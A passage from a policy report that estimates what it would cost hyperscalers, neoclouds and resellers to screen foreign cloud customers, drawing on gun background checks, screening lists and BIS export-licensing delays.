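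The FBI also denies some buyers wrongly. It issued 116,587 denials in 2023 and received 22,615 challenges. It overturned the denial in 28 percent of those challenges, upheld it in 55 percent, and had not resolved the rest by the end of the year. The most common reason for overturning a denial was that fingerprints showed the record belonged to somebody else. The 6,263 overturned denials equal about 5 percent of the year's total. The true error rate could be higher because some wrongly denied buyers never complain, or lower because some overturned denials involved pardons or restored rights.

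A foreign company would find it harder to clear its name. It has no fingerprints to prove its identity, and it may share its name with several other companies once the name is transliterated into English. It would also have to argue with a US agency from abroad, perhaps over intelligence it is not allowed to see.

### What the dealer still has to do

A gun dealer still has plenty of paperwork, even though it doesn't judge the buyer's criminal record. It must obtain the completed form, check the buyer's identification, record its contact with the federal background check system (NICS) and log every gun it acquires or sells. It must also report anyone who buys several handguns within a few days. If the buyer doesn't collect the gun within 30 days of the check, the dealer must request a new check, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Firearm Background Checks*.

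The ten most common violations ATF lists for fiscal 2025 all concern this work. They include 40,763 failures to keep an accurate log, 23,415 failures to obtain a completed form, and 7,134 failures to verify or record identification. The numbers are high partly because a single shop can commit hundreds of violations by repeating one mistake. ATF made 8,472 compliance inspections that year, and 54 percent found no violations.

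Dealers also have no federal system for confirming that a driver's license is genuine, according to Giffords, so a buyer with a good forgery can pass if the name on it has a clean record. This weakness would matter more for cloud companies, which never meet most of their customers. Verifying identity and tracing owners make up most of the per-customer cost of cloud screening, and a system modeled on NICS would leave both to the provider.

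### Free lists of restricted parties

The US government also offers a cheaper form of help, the Consolidated Screening List. It combines eleven lists of restricted parties from the Departments of Commerce, State and the Treasury, according to the data catalog entry *Consolidated Screening List API*. Anyone can search it online, download it or connect software to it. If a customer's name appears to match, the company has to investigate further, as the International Trade Administration's *Consolidated Screening List* page explains.

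The data are free, but providers must pay staff to resolve possible matches. Suppose 1 percent of names produce a possible match and each takes ten minutes to resolve. A host with 20,000 customers would have 200 matches and spend about $3,900 on them at the Department of Commerce's assumed wage of $118 an hour. A GPU cloud with 200 customers would spend about $39, and its main expense would be connecting the list to its sign-up system. If a customer rents from five providers, each may have to resolve the same match.

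A company's absence from the list also protects the provider less than a "proceed" from the FBI, because no official has examined that customer. The provider still has to act on what it knows about the customer, and may need to find out who owns it to use the list properly. In September 2025, Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended some restrictions to affiliates of listed companies, though it suspended this rule for a year that November.

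The list's usefulness also depends on officials adding the right companies. In a letter released by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote that BIS had added nobody to its Entity List, one of the lists involved, between October 9, 2025 and late July 2026. It had added 465 entries in 2023. She also cited reports that BIS had declined to add more than 100 companies flagged as security risks, so a provider that searched the list correctly could still accept them as customers.

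### How quickly BIS decides

Export licensing is the closest existing model for having an agency decide on cloud customers. BIS already handles applications under the November 2026 rule on remote access, and other departments help it judge foreign companies with information that a small neocloud could never obtain. But an applicant that hears nothing from BIS must keep waiting, whereas a gun dealer can usually complete a sale after three business days without an answer.

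BIS's *Procedures for processing license applications* sets a limit of 90 calendar days for resolving an application or referring it to the president. BIS has nine days for its first review, and other agencies then have 30 days to make a recommendation, according to CSIS, a Washington research institute. If the agencies disagree, the case goes to a committee. Some delays don't count toward the limit, such as time BIS spends waiting for the applicant to answer a question.

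BIS's *Annual Report to Congress* gives an average processing time of 62 days for 2025, a year in which the government shut down for 43 days. Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department* (2026) cites BIS's 2023 report and data from chip companies for earlier and narrower figures. CSIS surveyed exporters from January to March 2026.

| Period | Applications | Average processing time |
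|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2023 | All | 38 days |
| 2024 | All | 60 days |
| 2025 | All | 62 days |
| First half of 2025 | Chips for allies such as Canada, Japan and the UK | 76 days |
| Early 2026 survey | Mostly large technology exporters | Over 180 days at 56% of firms |

Nearly all of the rise from 38 days to 62 had happened by the end of 2024, before the current leadership took office, though Warren blamed that leadership for it. The number of applications processed fell from nearly 38,000 in fiscal 2023 to about 30,500 in 2025.

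The official average may leave out the longest delays because it covers only applications that BIS has decided. If BIS decides 90 easy cases in 30 days and leaves ten hard ones undecided for a year, the average is still 30 days. This could explain part of the gap between BIS's figures and the survey's. The US-China Business Council's *Stagnated US export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China* (2026) reports that some applications have been pending for one to two years. BIS's annual report does not give the size of the backlog.

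The survey is biased. CSIS received only 31 substantive responses, through trade associations that want faster licensing, and about two thirds came from the semiconductor industry. The median reported review was 210 days for firms that mainly export to China and 135 days for the seven that don't. Long waits therefore don't seem to be confined to China, the most sensitive destination, though seven firms are too few to be sure.

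### Whether the agency has enough staff

BIS has about 500 employees and lost a series of longtime officials in 2025, according to *Opportunities Amid The Challenges Of Trump's BIS Shake-Up* (Timura and Toussaint, 2026). Warren's letter puts staff losses across the whole Department of Commerce at roughly 20 percent. BIS's staffing problems began before these departures. GAO found that the agency had made no long-term workforce plan since 2016 although its workload had grown, as Export Compliance Daily reported in *BIS Needs Better Communication About Export Licenses With Other Agencies, GAO Says* (2025).

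The Department of Commerce budgeted for the equivalent of two full-time officials to process providers' notifications under the 2024 cloud proposal. If these officials spent their combined 4,000 hours a year deciding on individual customers instead, at 20 minutes each, they could decide about 12,000 cases.

That would be more than enough for the 2,000 new foreign accounts in the Department's low case, but its high case had about 1.8 million. Deciding on that many accounts at 20 minutes each would take 300 officials, equal to more than half of BIS's staff.

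A program limited to GPU clouds is more realistic. If SemiAnalysis's 209 providers each had 100 new foreign customers a year and each decision took three hours, the agency would need about 31 officials. If software could clear 90 percent of applicants immediately, the agency would need only three. The FBI immediately clears about that share of gun buyers, but it searches records of American residents. An agency would probably clear a smaller share of foreign companies immediately, at least until it had built up its own files.

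### What waiting costs a neocloud

The robotics company in Singapore wants 64 GPUs for three months. Suppose that the small neocloud needs an agency's approval first, and that preparing the request takes a manager 20 hours and a lawyer ten. At the Department's wages, that costs $3,930. The lost rent while the GPUs stand idle is

W = 24 × p × G × d × i

where p is the hourly price of a GPU, G is the number of GPUs, d is the number of days spent waiting, and i is the share of that time for which the neocloud can't rent them to somebody else.

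At $2 an hour per GPU, a neocloud loses $3,072 in rent each day that 64 GPUs sit idle, so the paperwork costs less than a day and a half of rent. If the neocloud has no other customer during a 62-day wait, it loses about $190,000. If it rents the GPUs out for half of that time, it still loses about $95,000, roughly the Department's high estimate of what a firm's entire screening program costs for a year.

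A hyperscaler could usually rent the 64 GPUs to other customers while it waited. The small GPU cloud with $5 million in revenue has only about 285 GPUs rented out, so this one request would tie up the equivalent of more than a fifth of them. The robotics company also probably wouldn't wait two months for a three-month rental. It would go to a provider that didn't need approval, and the neocloud would have to find a new customer.

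When the license is for the chips themselves, the neocloud has an empty site instead of idle GPUs. It earns nothing from the site but may still owe rent and interest. If it has borrowed $10 million at an assumed 12 percent, the interest alone is about $3,300 a day.

Exporters' experience suggests these losses are common. In the CSIS survey, 54 percent of firms had lost business or contracts because of licensing delays, and 42 percent had paid to hold inventory. Several had hired law firms with personal connections to BIS officials just to learn the status of an application. Small companies are less able to buy such access, and hardly any took part in the survey.

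BIS approved 85 percent of applications in fiscal 2023, which means much of the cost of delay falls on sales the government considers acceptable.

The regulations already give BIS 90 days to decide, but applicants have little recourse when it misses that limit. *Meeks, Issa Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Address Historic Backlog*, from House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats, describes a bill that would direct BIS to decide within the same 90 days. The bill's audit and reporting requirements might help more than its deadline. The three-day limit for gun sales protects dealers because they can go ahead with the sale when it expires. Letting cloud providers do the same would be reckless for Chinese companies that want to rent thousands of GPUs, but it could work for small customers from low-risk countries.

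### Which costs disappear and which move

A central decision would change who pays for each part of screening:

| Cost | Who would bear it |
|---|---|
| Expert judgment of a customer's risk | The agency, paid for by taxpayers or fees |
| Legal doubt about whom to accept | Nobody, if following the agency's answer protects the provider |
| Searching government lists | Mostly the agency |
| Collecting details and verifying identity | The provider |
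| Tracing owners | The provider, unless the agency takes this on |
| Keeping records and preparing for inspections | The provider |
| Closing accounts and keeping barred customers out | The provider |
| Waiting for an answer | The provider and the customer |
| Appealing a wrong refusal | The customer and the agency |

The saving per customer would be small. In the earlier example of an hour-long check on a foreign company, judging the risk and recording the decision took 20 minutes. The provider would still have to record the agency's answer, so it would save less than $39 per customer, or less than $3,900 a year if it took on 100 new foreign customers.

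Legal protection could be worth far more to a small firm. A provider with an official approval on file no longer has to guess how much checking is enough. This matters more as enforcement becomes stricter. BIS reports that penalties in its cases rose from about $16 million in 2024 to about $324 million in 2025. *Mind the Gap* (Powers, 2026) notes that the Department of Commerce is also engaging less with industry. The protection would have to cover honest mistakes in the details the provider sends. Otherwise, the provider would no longer have to judge customers but would still have to guess how carefully to verify them.

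Providers would also avoid some of the fixed cost, because they would all use the same form and procedure, as gun dealers do. But a model program that the government accepted would save them the same amount without making anyone wait.

Moving the judgment to an agency saves little by itself. Twenty minutes of an official's time costs about $34 at the Department's rate, $5 less than the same time at a provider. If the agency recovered this through a fee, a customer spending $250 a year on a cheap server would pay almost 14 percent more. The economy as a whole saves much only if the agency automates most decisions or several providers can rely on the same decision.

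Gun permits are approvals that a customer can reuse. According to Giffords, 28 states issue permits that let the holder skip the federal check at the shop for up to five years. A cloud customer could similarly get an approval number from the agency and show it to any provider. But a permit can remain valid after the facts behind it change. Someone who commits a crime after receiving one can still buy guns if the state doesn't revoke it promptly, and a robotics company could be sold to a Chinese parent the week after its approval. The agency would need a way to cancel approvals and alert every provider.

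### What providers and agencies can each see

The best argument for leaving the decision with providers is that they see what customers do. A provider can notice that a customer who signed up to run an online shop is scanning thousands of other computers, or that five supposedly unrelated accounts pay with the same card. An agency that approves customers at sign-up doesn't see this. A front company with clean documents would pass the agency's check, just as someone buying a gun for a friend with a criminal record passes the FBI's background check.

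A gun dealer can refuse a sale even after the FBI has said "proceed", for instance if the buyer's friend picks out the gun and pays for it. A cloud provider is better placed to spot misuse because it can keep monitoring the customer after the sale. An agency's approval should therefore not oblige a provider to serve a customer, or to keep serving one that behaves suspiciously. The provider would still need staff who can recognize abuse, which is one of the harder costs for a small host to bear.

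An agency has the advantage of seeing requests from every provider. It could add up the GPUs that a Chinese-owned company rents from several unconnected operators, none of which could see that the total exceeds the November rule's threshold. It could also check the company against intelligence reports and find that its director had run another firm already barred under a different name.

A cloud agency could add up one company's rentals from several operators only if it kept records of its approvals. NICS, the FBI's background check system for gun sales, deletes the record of an approval within 24 hours, so the FBI does not build up a list of lawful gun buyers. That protects privacy, but it is also why dealers have to report multiple handgun sales separately. If a cloud agency kept its records, it would hold a list of who rents computing power from whom, which would be valuable to foreign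 spies and to the providers' competitors.

The two kinds of knowledge can be combined if providers report suspicious behavior and the agency warns other providers about the customer. The agency would have to respond within hours, because a hacker can move to another provider the same day. A licensing office that takes 62 days could help decide who may rent thousands of GPUs for a year, but it would do little to stop someone who needs one server for a few hours.

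## The same costs applied to a hyperscaler, a neocloud and a reseller

A screening rule that costs a hyperscaler a negligible share of its revenue could cost a small reseller about 4 percent of its revenue. That figure comes from an illustrative calculation that applies the earlier cost estimates to three invented companies and then to four ways of organizing the checks. The reseller has the heaviest burden under almost every set of assumptions. The main exception is a long wait for a government decision, which can leave a neocloud with GPUs it can't rent out.

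### The three companies

| | Hyperscaler | Neocloud | Reseller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly revenue | $100 billion | $500 million | $5 million |
| New accounts checked per year | 1,000,000 | 200 | 500 |
| Revenue per checked account | $100,000 | $2.5 million | $10,000 |

The account numbers are guesses, but the two larger revenue figures are realistic. Google's cloud revenue comes to about $108 billion a year and Amazon's to about $175 billion, based on Synergy Research Group's third-quarter 2026 figures.

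The closest match for the neocloud is Nscale, a British company that filed to go public in September 2026. Its revenue was $140.6 million in the first half of the year, according to Deutscher's *Data center builder Nscale files for IPO after multibillion-dollar Anthropic deal* (2026). The Next Web's *Nscale wants a $51bn US IPO* reports that about $37 million of that came in the first quarter, so the second quarter brought in about $104 million, or $415 million a year at that pace. CoreWeave is far larger and expects revenue of $13.0 billion to $13.3 billion in 2026, according to trend.at's *CoreWeave übertrifft Umsatzprognosen deutlich* (2026).

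The reseller's figures are the least certain of the three, because companies that small rarely publish accounts. As in the earlier example, the reseller keeps 10 cents of each dollar it takes in and passes the rest to its supplier.

### If every provider judges alone

The first version uses the Department of Commerce's high estimate for its 2024 proposal, a fixed cost of $57,830 a year plus $38.94 for each new account. All three companies pay the same amounts:

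Hyperscaler: $57,830 + $38.94 × 1,000,000 ≈ $39.0 million

Neocloud: $57,830 + $38.94 × 200 ≈ $65,600

Reseller: $57,830 + $38.94 × 500 ≈ $77,300

The second version replaces the Department's cost of developing a program with the $1 million that a member of i2Coalition expected to spend, or about $133,000 a year. That raises the fixed cost to about $189,600.

| Share of revenue | Hyperscaler | Neocloud | Reseller |
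|---|---|---|---|
| Department's high estimate | 0.04% | 0.01% | 1.5% |
| With $1 million to set up | 0.04% | 0.04% | 4.2% |

The hyperscaler spends by far the most, but nearly all of it goes to checking a million accounts, so the extra setup cost makes no visible difference. The neocloud and the reseller spend similar amounts, and screening costs the reseller a much larger share of its revenue only because that revenue is a hundredth of the neocloud's. The reseller keeps $500,000 after paying its supplier, and screening costs 15 percent of that in the first version and 42 percent in the second.

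### Which assumptions change the ranking

The order of the hyperscaler and the neocloud is fragile. Their shares are equal when

(F + 1,000,000v) ÷ $100 billion = (F + 200v) ÷ $500 million

where F is the fixed cost and v the cost per account. This simplifies to F ≈ 4,824v. At $38.94 per account, the neocloud's share overtakes the hyperscaler's once the fixed cost passes about $188,000, which is almost exactly the fixed cost in the second version.

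With automation, screening also takes a larger share of the neocloud's revenue than of the hyperscaler's. If software costing $200,000 a year cut the hyperscaler's cost per account to $5, its total screening cost would fall to about $5.4 million, or 0.005 percent of revenue. The neocloud has too few accounts for the software to save it money.

More thorough reviews have the same effect. The neocloud's 200 reviews would cost $900,000 at $4,500 each, the top of the range in the bank survey that i2Coalition cited. That would bring its share to about 0.2 percent. A more likely three hours of staff time per customer would bring it to 0.05 percent. Each review would have to cost about $104,000 for the neocloud's share to match the reseller's 4.2 percent.

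A hyperscaler's fixed cost would be higher than a reseller's, but even a cost 100 times larger would raise its share only to 0.06 percent. A reseller with a simple business might need just the low number of hours, which would reduce its share from 4.2 to 3.3 percent, or from 1.5 to 0.7 percent without the $1 million.

If the reseller's revenue and accounts grew at the same rate, the fixed cost would become negligible, but it would still spend $38.94 of every $10,000 in revenue on checks. That share, 0.39 percent, is ten times the hyperscaler's. To reduce it, the reseller would need automated checks or bigger customers.

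Neoclouds can change size so quickly that a single year's share of revenue is misleading. The Next Web reports that Nscale's revenue was about $33 million in 2025. With that revenue and the second version's costs, the neocloud's share would have been 0.6 percent instead of 0.04 percent. If it had paid the $1 million in cash that year, the setup alone would have cost 3 percent of revenue. Still, Deutscher reports that Nscale lost $1.02 billion in the first half of 2026, so a $1 million system would hardly have affected its survival.

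### Four ways to organize the checks

The next comparison keeps the $1 million setup cost for companies that build their own system, since the Department's figure leaves out the engineering.

**Every provider judges alone.** This is the second version above. The companies check customers while they negotiate or sign them up, so nobody waits.

With a shared service, 50 small providers split the cost of one $1 million system. Each also pays $50,000 to connect to it and $10,000 a year to maintain the connection. They can look up half their new customers for $5 each instead of checking them. The hyperscaler joins but keeps its own system. Even if the small providers check 500 accounts each and the hyperscaler reuses every result, those results cover only 25,000 of its million new accounts.

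**When a government agency decides** whether each new customer is acceptable, the provider still collects the details, verifies identity and traces owners. The Department's figure of 20 minutes per account covers only that work, so the cost per account stays the same. The agency's standard procedures cut program updates from three a year to one, which saves $26,400. Sending the agency a request takes no extra staff time.

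**A duty limited to large users.** Providers check only customers who rent more than 12,000,000 TPP (about 760 H100s, or $13.3 million a year), the threshold that Morrison Foerster describes in the November 2026 export rule. The hyperscaler has 1,000 such new customers and the neocloud has ten, and each review costs $4,500. Both companies can exchange documents by email, so they don't need the $1 million system. The reseller's revenue is only $5 million, so it can't have a customer that large. Reading the rule costs it $240 a year, and it spends a day each year reporting its totals to its supplier.

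| Arrangement | Hyperscaler | Neocloud | Reseller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every provider judges alone | 0.039% | 0.039% | 4.2% |
| Shared service | 0.038% | 0.016% | 1.7% |
| Government decision, no wait | 0.039% | 0.034% | 3.7% |
| Government decision, 62-day wait | 0.21% | 1.7% | 4.0% |
| Large users only | 0.005% | 0.021% | 0.024% |

The shared service reduces the reseller's yearly cost from about $209,000 to $87,000. Nearly all of the saving comes from splitting the setup cost, and only about $8,500 comes from reusing other providers' checks. The result depends heavily on the cost of setting up a system alone. The service saves money if that cost is more than about $81,000 for the reseller or $120,000 for the neocloud. If the Department's figure of $9,440 is right, both would spend less on their own.

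The reseller could also save by using its supplier's program and sign-up system, if the supplier offered them for free. Its share would then fall to 1.5 percent, or to 0.7 percent if the supplier also handled the updates.

Limiting the duty to large users is by far the cheapest option for the reseller, reducing its cost to about $1,200 a year, but it leaves the cheap servers that hackers use unchecked. The estimate of $4,500 per review is also high. The Department of Commerce estimated that reporting a foreign customer's AI training run would take 20 minutes on average and cost about $39.

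A general US rule could probably take this form without a new executive order, because Executive Order 13984 lets the Secretary of Commerce exempt specific types of account as well as whole providers.

A government decision saves the companies little even without a wait, and it adds a cost to taxpayers that the table leaves out. If officials spent 20 minutes on each of the hyperscaler's million accounts, the work would require about 167 full-time staff and cost about $34 million a year. The neocloud's 200 requests could also wait behind the hyperscaler's unless the agency ran a separate queue for them.

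The requests would also have to be simple. In the earlier example of a neocloud seeking approval for one customer, preparing the application cost $3,930. At that price, the reseller's 500 requests would cost almost $2 million, or 39 percent of its revenue.

### The cost of idle GPUs

The cost of waiting, as a share of revenue, is roughly

q × (d ÷ 365) × i

where q is the share of the company's capacity that goes to newly checked customers in a year, and d and i are again the days of waiting and the idle share of that time. The table assumes that q is 20 percent and d is 62 days, the export licensing average for 2025. The neocloud's GPUs earn nothing for half of the wait:

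0.20 × (62 ÷ 365) × 0.5 ≈ 1.7%

That is about $8.5 million a year, 50 times what the neocloud would spend on screening under a government decision. Each day of waiting costs the neocloud about $137,000, so a delay of 1.25 days costs as much as a year of screening.

Nscale's figures give a rough check on the $2 hourly price behind the earlier idle-GPU estimates. Deutscher reports that the company has deployed 25,000 GPUs. If all were running throughout the second quarter, they earned an average of about $1.90 an hour each. The true figure is probably higher, because Nscale may have installed some of them after the quarter began.

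The hyperscaler has many other customers, so the table assumes that its capacity sits idle for only 5 percent of the wait. That idle time still costs it $170 million, more than four times its screening cost. The reseller buys capacity only when a customer needs it, so it has nothing idle and loses only its margin, about $17,000. If it had committed to buying the capacity in advance, it would lose about $85,000 and its share would rise to 5.4 percent.

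The government arrangement can hurt the neocloud more than the reseller. If the Department's $9,440 is the right setup cost, the reseller's share with a 62-day wait is about 1.4 percent, while the neocloud's is still 1.7 percent. Which of them it hurts more therefore depends on the setup cost and the length of the wait, both of which are uncertain.

The idle share is also uncertain. In August 2026, CoreWeave's chief executive described its near-term capacity as "effectively sold out" (Gerut, 2026, *CoreWeave CEO Michael Intrator cites ‘sold out’ capacity*). A neocloud with a queue of customers could rent the GPUs to another customer, but only one the agency had already approved. If its GPUs were idle for 5 percent of the wait instead of 50, its total share would fall from 1.7 to 0.2 percent. Demand could also weaken. trend.at reports that CoreWeave's shares lost more than 40 percent in October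 2026 amid fears of an AI bubble.

Clearing most customers immediately would help about as much. If only a tenth of customers waited the full 62 days, the neocloud's total share would again be about 0.2 percent.

Private checks can be slow too. The banks in the survey that i2Coalition cited took at least 31 days per review. If the neocloud took that long and couldn't use the GPUs for half of that time, it would lose about $4.2 million a year, far more than the reviews would cost even at $4,500 each. A neocloud that judges its own customers can at least review the most urgent customer first, or do the checks while the lawyers negotiate the contract.

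### Where the cases agree and differ

The company that signs the contract with a customer is best placed to collect the customer's name and ownership details, whether it is a hyperscaler, a neocloud or a reseller. A hyperscaler can see both the names and the computing use of customers who buy from it directly. When customers buy through a reseller, the reseller knows their names and the hyperscaler sees their computing use.

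A neocloud may know a few customers very well. Nscale's include Microsoft, Anthropic and the robot maker Figure AI, and a provider can confirm the identity of such companies in minutes. It is harder to establish what they run on the machines. i2Coalition told the Department that providers cannot monitor customers' workloads and would have to rely on what customers report. Billing records would still show how much capacity a customer rents, which is all the information a duty limited to large users would require.

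Under the 2024 proposal, each company, including an American reseller, would be liable for its own checks. A $250,000 civil penalty would be trivial for the hyperscaler. It would equal 0.05 percent of the neocloud's revenue and 5 percent of the reseller's, so the reseller has the most to gain from a legal right to rely on someone else's check or on an agency's answer.

How fast screening must be depends more on the type of sale than on the company. Self-service customers of a hyperscaler or reseller and on-demand customers of a neocloud expect a server within minutes, so any agency deciding on them would have to answer automatically.

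Large neocloud contracts leave much more time for a decision. Nscale's last 5.7 years on average, according to The Energy Mag's *Nvidia-Backed Nscale Touts $103 Billion Contract Book Ahead of IPO*, and 62 days is 3 percent of that. The company often signs a contract before it has the machines to fulfill it. It has deployed 25,000 GPUs and lists 461,000 as "active and contracted". An agency could decide on such a customer during construction without leaving any GPUs idle, although lenders might hold back money until it decided. If the machines were already installed, a 62-day decision on one customer renting 760 GPUs would cost the neocloud about $1.1 million, again assuming the GPUs sat idle half the time.

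The hyperscaler and the neocloud can absorb the fixed cost. The reseller can't easily do so unless other firms share the cost or its supplier pays it. A government decision would help the reseller little, because it would still have to build its own sign-up system. If the duty covered only large users, the reseller would avoid nearly all of the fixed cost, and the companies still paying it would have customers who spend at least $13 million a year.
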